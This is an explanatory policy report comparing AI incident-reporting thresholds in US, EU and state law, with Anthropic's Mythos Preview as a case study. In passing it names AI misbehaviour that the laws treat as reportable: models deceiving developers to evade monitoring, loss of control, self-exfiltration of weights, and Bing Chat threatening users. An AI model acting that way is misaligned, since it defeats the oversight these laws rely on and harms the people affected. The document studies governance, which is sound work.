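# Tiered reporting thresholds for AI systems whose hazards are poorly understood

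## What a reporting threshold is and when a hazard counts as poorly understood

A reporting threshold is the line above which the developer of an AI system must tell a public authority that it plans to train a large model, that a test gave a worrying result, or that something went wrong. The line may be a number, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, or a kind of event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). When a law sets several thresholds, each with its own deadline and required report contents, the resulting levels of duty are called tiers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused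 harm but did not.

A reporting threshold is hardest to set for hazards whose size nobody yet knows. On 24 February 2026 the American developer Anthropic opened an early version of a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its own staff. It first held a 24-hour internal review, which it had never done before, because signs of unusual strength during training had worried it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published on 7 April, testing then revealed a "striking leap" in cyber ability, and the model could, without human help, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic had not trained it to do this. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

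Those two dates are six weeks apart, but Anthropic did talk to the government. A company official told Axios for *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that it had been briefing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Commerce Department. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials before the public launch.

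It is less clear whether any law required the company to do so. California's SB 53, the first major US state law on the most powerful models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) interpret three of the definition's four categories as requiring actual harm, and the fourth as requiring a model that deceives its own developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. On that reading, a newly discovered ability alone fits none of them. A separate duty on large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own risk assessments is more likely to apply. California might then have learned of the ability only with the next summary, and only if the company had treated it as a matter of catastrophic risk.

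Anthropic says its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk.

### Four kinds of report

Laws and proposals ask developers for four kinds of report, which reach the authority at different points in a model's life.

Advance notice of a training run is the earliest kind of report. President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to tell the government when they planned to train models using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The government receives such a notice before anyone, including the developer, knows what the model will be able to do.

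The same order also called for findings on biological threats, cyber threats and a model's capacity to copy itself. These findings were to come from red-team exercises, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

Periodic risk summaries are due on a schedule, whether or not a discovery or mishap has occurred. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), summaries under SB 53 cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models and are due every three months or at another reasonable interval.

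An incident report is a formal notification to a designated authority after an event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards institute, distinguishes these reports from information sharing, which runs continuously and in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. An incident report can be very short. Under the Californian text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

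Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort the same material by content and by who should see it:

- **Development and deployment** covers current and upcoming training runs, with their architecture, computing and data, and the uses a developer expects. Only government receives it, because competitors could exploit it.
- **Risks and harms** covers the results of safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, near misses included. Other developers and independent experts receive it too.
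- **Mitigations** covers technical safeguards, monitoring, security and staff screening, along with occasions on which these failed or the developer never adopted them. It goes to the same wider group.

A developer receives other companies' information only if it contributes its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories of information overlap, since a new method for controlling a model's behavior is both a detail of development and a safeguard.

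Their scheme would have covered the Mythos finding. The cybersecurity appendix lists evidence that a system can discover vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits, and does not require any harm to have occurred. They leave open what would trigger a report. A developer might report a fixed number of days before release, or when a system crosses a capability or risk threshold, which they suspect is harder to define.

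### What a duty to report leaves alone

A developer that has filed its report may proceed without waiting for the permission that licensing would require. According to Encode AI, the White House considered something like licensing in 2026, in an executive order that would, in part, require government testing and approval before release. The presidential adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to approving a new drug.

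A duty to install safeguards is also different, because it dictates what the developer must do about the hazard. SB 53 mostly avoids imposing such a duty, and people disagree about whether it should. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could lawfully announce that it does almost nothing about these risks. The group prefers New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safety protocols in the version the legislature first passed. Later amendments moved that act closer to SB 53 (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relies on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

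A low threshold is easier to defend for reporting than for licensing, though this does not yet show that a low reporting threshold is worth having. A false alarm takes up some staff time if it only triggers a short confidential notice, but may delay a release by months if it triggers a halt.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 specialists in 2024. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and most wanted companies to disclose when they cross one. They did not agree on what else a company should then do. The questionnaire defined a threshold as a point above which extra safeguards become necessary, so the answers support reporting at thresholds that already require safeguards but provide little evidence about a lower threshold that exists only to produce reports.

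### Four meanings of "lower"

A proposal to lower a reporting threshold can mean covering smaller models, including less severe events, requiring reports on weaker evidence, or setting earlier deadlines.

According to Kolt and colleagues, the 2023 executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. While drafting SB 53, California's legislators raised the severity required for some categories of critical safety incident. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited those categories to incidents that actually result in harm. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days ordinarily and 24 hours in urgent cases.

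| What moves | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | A general model above 10^26 operations | A genetic-sequence model above 10^23 operations |
| Severity of event | Theft of model weights that leads to injury or death | Theft of model weights with no harm so far |
| Strength of evidence | An event that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | An unexpected test result that nobody can yet interpret |
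| Deadline | 15 days after the incident | 24 hours after the incident |

The evidence a threshold requires is the easiest of these to overlook, because it is implied by the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company framework, which it marks down as vague, that promises to "aim to share relevant information" with government. The promise takes effect once the company itself has assessed that a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, an assessment in which an outsider might have wanted a say. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about the state laws, where meeting the definition requires information that the report is supposed to produce.

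The thresholds for compute, severity, evidence and deadline can be set separately. Arnold and Llerena would lower the severity and evidence thresholds, so that model theft, loss of control and unexpected behaviour are reportable even without harm. But they would allow more time for many of these reports and keep the rapid deadline for the few incidents that need an emergency response. Each change also burdens developers differently. A lower compute threshold brings in more developers, while a lower severity or evidence threshold draws more reports from the same ones. A shorter deadline adds no reports, but it takes up engineers' time while they are still trying to contain the problem.

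### Hazard, risk and the means of measuring them

A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk also takes into account how likely and how severe the harm would be. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, for example, is a hazard. Anthropic limited the model to about 40 organisations that would use it to secure their own and open-source software, which left the hazard unchanged but presumably lowered the risk. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that rivals would release comparable models within six to 18 months, which would limit how long the restriction helped.

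Regulators cannot measure risk directly, so they base thresholds on things they can observe. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Another is performance on a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a finished or partly trained model can do. In one such test, Mythos Preview reproduced software vulnerabilities and built working demonstrations of them on the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases.

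In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats compute as a first filter and capability as a better guide to danger. A threshold based directly on risk, stated as a probability and an amount of damage, would be better still, but the Forum considers such thresholds hard to apply at present because the risk estimates are unreliable.

### Three ways of not understanding a hazard

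A risk is established when people agree on how it could cause harm and have enough evidence to estimate its likelihood and severity. The Forum's example is aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. A hazard is poorly understood when nobody can yet determine its mechanism, likelihood or severity with useful confidence, and this happens in at least three ways.

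A hazard can count as poorly understood because nobody can give a believable account of how the model's behaviour would cause damage, so nobody knows which ability to test or which events to count. The World Internet Conference says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems, are "insufficiently understood". People have written detailed scenarios for some of these risks but have expressed little more than a general worry about others.

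Mythos Preview poses a hazard whose path to harm is known but whose likelihood is not, even though its abilities came as a surprise. Criminals and states routinely exploit software flaws, and Axios notes that China had already used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. In April 2026, nobody could calculate how often a much stronger model would lead to serious damage once attackers had one, or how far the defenders' head start would offset it.

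A hazard can be poorly understood even when the path to harm is known, if the capability it requires is hard to measure. Anthropic has a threshold for models that speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model's gains had exceeded the earlier trend, and the company had to judge how much of the excess came from AI doing the research. A duty to report only when a model crosses the threshold would not have required a report here, although the company's doubt was worth knowing about.

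Schuett and colleagues' questionnaire listed possible obstacles to setting thresholds, three of which correspond to these gaps: no agreed threat models (accounts of how harm would occur), no reliable methods of estimating risk, and limited evaluations. Participants generally agreed that the last two were real difficulties.

Each gap needs different information to close it. When the path to harm is unknown, a capability threshold helps little, and an authority learns more from plain descriptions of behaviour that the developer did not expect. When the likelihood is unknown, the authority needs counts of incidents and near misses that every developer collects in the same way. When the problem is measurement, outsiders need the raw results and the test method so that they can check a developer's claim that the model passed.

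Someone also has to decide which hazards count as poorly understood. The developer usually knows the most about a hazard, but it has a motive to understate it. Participants in the survey warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold. If poorly understood hazards carried the stricter duty, a company could avoid it by declaring a hazard well understood and small.

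### The two positions

One view is that reporting thresholds should be lower for poorly understood hazards than for established risks, because governments learn about these hazards from early reports. The other is that the duty to report should apply only to severe harm with an agreed causal path, because the burden of reports below that threshold outweighs their value.

Much of the disagreement is about what people can learn from a report. Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on which information would most change the public's or the government's understanding of a risk, which favours reporting unfamiliar hazards. A sceptic could reply that an authority may learn nothing from an event nobody can interpret, particularly if it is short of technical staff. Kolt and colleagues list weak institutional capacity among the obstacles to their scheme.

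The two sides also disagree about the burdens of reporting, some of which are greater than paperwork. Kolt and colleagues mention leaked trade secrets, damaged reputations and legal liability, and they warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous testing. If that effect is strong, a lower threshold could leave everyone knowing less. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this danger and propose minimum testing requirements, so that a company cannot avoid a report by skipping the test.

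Both arguments depend on whether the chosen measure tracks the hazard. If dangerous ability does not rise with training compute, lowering the compute threshold mostly adds harmless models. The Forum notes that even current compute thresholds can miss small dangerous models while giving evaluators too many large benign ones to assess.

The positions also differ on whether anyone will revise the tiers. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to matter less once people understand them, and they want regulators to have the power to change the list. A low threshold is easier to accept as a temporary rule than as a permanent one, so anyone who doubts that officials will ever raise it has reason to oppose it from the start.

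## The reporting thresholds now in law

American and European lawmakers base their reporting thresholds mainly on training compute, company revenue and the severity of harm. None of the regimes described here explicitly lowers a threshold because a hazard is poorly understood. Some provisions do treat unfamiliar hazards differently, occasionally by covering them early but more often by excluding them.

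### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirements were based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. The order set two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition.

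A separate threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take a little under 12 days, though real training runs would take longer because they reach only a fraction of the theoretical maximum. The government would therefore have known where somebody could train a reportable model, even if nobody had announced plans to train one.

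Developers above the model thresholds had to describe their current and planned training, the security around it, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests. They had to report these results even if the tests found nothing alarming. They would have had to report findings like those on Mythos Preview to the Commerce Department if the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau if they planned, in the next six months, any training runs above 10^26 operations or any clusters above a similar hardware threshold. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

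Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The first was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The federal reporting duty ended a few weeks before anyone released a model above its general threshold, although it had also covered planned training.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

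The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above this figure has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Maldonado notes that the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no fixed number for them. The Act treats compute as evidence of capability, and a developer can contest the presumption with better evidence.

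Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the two weeks can start before training has finished. When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the stricter tier.

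This allocation of the burden of proof matters when the evidence is poor, because a developer that cannot show what its model can do remains subject to the additional duties until someone rebuts the presumption. No American state law works this way. However, the presumption applies to a whole model and does not single out poorly understood hazards.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 operations in the stricter tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of business users in the EU. A small model with surprising abilities could enter the tier this way, but only after someone noticed them.

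The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure. Maldonado, writing after Illinois became the third American state with a comparable law, still gives it as the Act's figure.

Article 55 requires the developer of a model in the systemic-risk tier to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

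The Act leaves "undue delay" undefined. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies deadlines for companies that choose to sign it as a way of showing that they comply. The deadline for a first report, counted from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved, depends on what happened:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
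- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's copying of its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

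Severity alone does not explain this order, since a report on a failed power grid is due eight days earlier than a report on a death. A plausible reason is that damage to infrastructure or a stolen model can keep spreading, which makes a warning more useful in the first few days. The five-day category also covers a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model, including their assessment of its risks, by the time they put it on the European market. Maldonado describes the Code as narrowing systemic risk to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Every signatory must assess those risks, but must also look for others that its model might pose. The AI Office can therefore learn of an unfamiliar hazard from a model report before any incident, if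 the developer has looked for it.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations. They impose additional duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover a company that only builds on somebody else's model.

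The New York text counts the computing used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Without that clause, a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and add much of its ability afterwards.

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out the four kinds of event that qualify:

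- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

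New York adopted the same wording, and National Law Review (2026) summarises Illinois's definition in nearly the same terms.

The term "catastrophic risk" appears in two of the four. The statutes define it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. Damage on the same scale by any other route does not count. Harmful manipulation of the public, which the European Code lists as a systemic risk, is not listed separately among the three.

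Legislators narrowed SB 53 in other ways besides limiting some categories of incident to actual harm. According to the committee's analysis, to address opponents' concerns they raised the revenue figure for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed a planned requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted developers of models below 10^26 operations from the mandatory duties. The text that CounselStack reproduces only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

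### Deadlines and recipients in the states

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. This difference in wording may matter as much as the difference in time. A company in California could spend weeks investigating a suspicious event and argue that it had discovered nothing until the investigation ended, an argument that would be much harder to make in New York. Illinois also allows 72 hours and counts from reasonable belief.

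All three states require a faster warning, within 24 hours, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The warning goes to the appropriate police or public safety body. In New York, the warning does not replace the 72-hour report (Mondaq, 2026; Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

A complete report would be hard to file within three days. The Californian and New York laws require only a few basic facts and let the developer file an amended report when it learns more, so the office that receives the first version may have very little to act on.

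Large developers must regularly submit summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries have no severity threshold, so they can report a hazard that has harmed nobody. In California, a developer can replace the three-month interval between summaries with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing. New York's office must agree to any alternative, and its guidance currently sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

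California takes both kinds of report through an online portal run by Cal OES's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) programme. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal. New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it, and large developers must register there by 1 January. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened. In Illinois, incident reports go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the attorney general.

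New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report incidents even if their revenue is $500 million or less. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the law as one for companies with revenue above that amount, which is true of its registration and safety framework requirements. The Assembly version of the amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a *large* frontier developer fails to report. Illinois sets the same fines for large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must therefore report incidents but faces no comparable fine for failing to do so.

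Illinois does more than the other two to check what companies say. From 2028, it requires large developers to pay for an annual independent audit and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The audit mainly concerns compliance with the act, but an auditor with experience of frontier models might notice an event that the company should have reported and didn't.

The states will publish little from individual reports. California and New York exempt incident reports and risk summaries from their public records laws. California's emergency office will produce an annual anonymized, aggregated account of incidents from January 2027, and New York's office will do the same from January 2028. These accounts may cover few incidents because there are few frontier developers and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow.

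### The wider definition New York dropped

New York's legislature had at first chosen a much lower severity threshold. In an early print of the bill on the New York State Senate website, a "safety incident" did not have to harm anyone. It had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with critical harm meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Four kinds of event could supply that evidence:

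- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of its weights;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of the model.

The deadline was already 72 hours. National Law Review found the same list, or most of it, in the act as it stood before the March 2026 amendment, so the list lasted well beyond the drafting stage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. She signed the amendment, which replaced the whole article, on 27 March 2026, so the wider definition never took effect.

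Suppose thieves copy a model's weights but nobody has misused them yet. The developer would have had three days to report the theft under New York's original definition, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A signatory of the European Code has five days to report a serious breach. California's law and New York's current one require no incident report for the theft itself, because it has not led to death or injury.

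The early definition still would not have covered every worrying discovery. "Demonstrable evidence" is a high standard for a hazard that nobody can measure, and a surprising test result, obtained at a tester's request, would not obviously fit any of the four categories. But the definition would have covered strange behaviour sooner than the current law does, because an engineer can observe a model acting without instructions before anyone knows what damage might follow.

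In the amendment, the legislature finds that timely incident reports will help the government monitor "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But under the narrower definition, a newly emerged capability is not by itself a critical safety incident. DIGIT may be able to narrow this gap, since *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets it consider additional reporting requirements when it writes rules.

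### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a federal reporting law to replace the revoked order. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which defined a frontier model the same way California does. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but the rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

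The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and shortens the incident reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. It would also lower the severity threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts four events that would each qualify as a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. By that count, the bill would cover more near misses than any of the three state laws.

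The FRONTIER Act's other tiers depend on company size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The top tier, "very large frontier developers", covers companies with still higher revenue and development spending. According to BillTrack50, licensed outside organisations would assess those companies continually, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These powers would make it harder to defend a low reporting threshold as a light burden, because developers would be reporting odd but harmless events to a government that could halt their work.

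The bill's effect on the states is unsettled. As introduced, it would have barred them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Ten days later the full text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. If the House does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

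California and New York have already prepared for a federal system. Their laws let state officials accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of compliance with state rules, if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### What determines the tier

Every regime uses model size to decide which developers are covered, and the American states also use revenue to decide which of them must produce risk summaries and safety frameworks. Revenue does not change the threshold for reporting an incident. Only the revoked executive order varied its compute threshold by subject, setting a lower one for models trained on biological data. Severity determines whether a developer must report an incident and how quickly, and the European Code has the most detailed rules for this.

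No regime explicitly sets its tiers by how well people understand a hazard, but the definitions tend to cover well-understood hazards more readily. American state law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and the EU's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. A hazard with a known path to harm but an unknown likelihood, such as a model's skill at writing exploits, may be foreseeable, but people could still dispute whether it is material. If nobody can describe the path to harm, a developer has good grounds for arguing that the risk was not foreseeable.

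Developers could set a lower threshold themselves for abilities they cannot yet measure well, though nothing requires them to. The states require a large developer's safety framework to explain how it defines the capability thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, and the laws allow "multiple-tiered thresholds". Crossing a company's own threshold does not in itself trigger an incident report to the state.

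New York and Illinois come closest to a lower standard of evidence because their reporting deadlines start when a developer reasonably believes a listed event has happened. This allows for uncertainty about whether the event happened, which is narrower than uncertainty about how dangerous an unlisted event might be.

| Regime | Measure | Value | Who reports | What | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
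| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training compute; cluster capacity | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Model developers; cluster owners | Training plans, security, weights, red-team results; cluster location and power | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training compute, as evidence of capability | 10^25 operations | Developers of general-purpose models | That the model meets the condition, with any rebuttal | Two weeks | European Commission |
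| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, incidents | Kind and severity of event | Serious incident | Developers of models with systemic risk | Incident and corrective measures | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53, incidents | Training compute and kind of event | 10^26 operations; critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Date, reasons, short description, whether internal use was involved | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or public safety body for the 24-hour warning |
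| New York RAISE Act, incidents (from 1 January 2027) | As California | As California | All frontier developers | As California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | DIGIT; police or public safety body for the 24-hour warning |
| Illinois SB 315, incidents (act in force 1 January 2027) | As California | Closely similar to California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; appropriate authorities for the 24-hour warning |
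| California and New York, risk summaries | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 operations; over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT |

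## The case for earlier reporting where less is known

Those who want lower reporting thresholds for poorly understood hazards begin with the question of who finds out first.

When a model gains a new ability, the engineers who work with it usually see the signs before anyone in government does. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes this point about a hypothetical government-run AI project and would require its technical teams to report to its leaders. Government presumably learns even later when the engineers work for a private company. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, complain that much of the best information on how far AI systems now automate AI research "remains inside company walls".

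Officials could ask for the information, but only if they knew there was something to ask about. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models. In August 2026 Representative George Whitesides (D-California) said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast developers were handing research over to their own models. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, his bill would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures, including estimates of work that no human had reviewed, though companies could decline to take part. That might help with automated research, which Congress already knows about, but it would do much less for an ability that nobody outside the company had thought of.

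Kolt and colleagues give three goals for reporting: making governments and other developers aware of risks, giving developers a reason to manage those risks better, and giving policymakers enough information to choose sensible rules. If a company reported a new biological capability, for instance, national security specialists could propose further tests. Reporting can serve the second goal even if no one learns anything from the report, because a company that knows outsiders will read its test results may be more careful from the start.

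Supporters also see reporting as much less of a burden than restriction. Fist and colleagues look for policies that would impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turned out to be unlikely. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they want Congress to require transparency about risk management and incidents. However, they think companies should publish the general science behind their progress voluntarily, and that some of the most sensitive findings may be fit only for the government to see.

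### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment for policymakers, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty of governing a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. Officials often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists, and early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how responding too early can entrench bad policy and responding too late can leave people exposed to serious harm.

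According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. Researchers now have robust evidence about some risks, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but they still rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for dangers that may come with future abilities.

Ziosi and colleagues see California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma because it produces evidence that later policies can use. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by, among other steps, making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

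Governor Gavin Newsom has moved somewhat in this direction. When he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, he objected that it addressed future risks that nobody had observed. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that include wider reporting of safety incidents (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of Kolt's paper, was one of the experts who advised him. The same recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, so reporting in California might become more burdensome than supporters assume.

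*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that evidence about AI hazards doesn't emerge by itself and that the evidence that does emerge is biased, which weakens the case for waiting for more. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, and then fixed the problems without publishing a report on their causes. Researchers also learn more about effects that are easy to measure, and a run of successes can hide a fault, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

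Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks. They criticise at length an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. But the two groups disagree less than the argument suggests, because Bommasani's group also calls for incident reporting, though without specifying what regulators should do about it. A short confidential report commits a government to very little, so someone could accept the high standard for restrictions and a much lower one for reports.

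The argument so far supports collecting evidence in general, but it does not yet show that the reporting threshold should be lower for a poorly understood hazard than for an established risk.

### Reporting the early signs of a capability

Some proposals would make developers report well before a model could do serious damage. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) want developers to report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires. They borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how an accident would unfold. They give the example of a burglar, who cannot break into a vault without knowing about locks, or work on a lock without being able to hold the tools.

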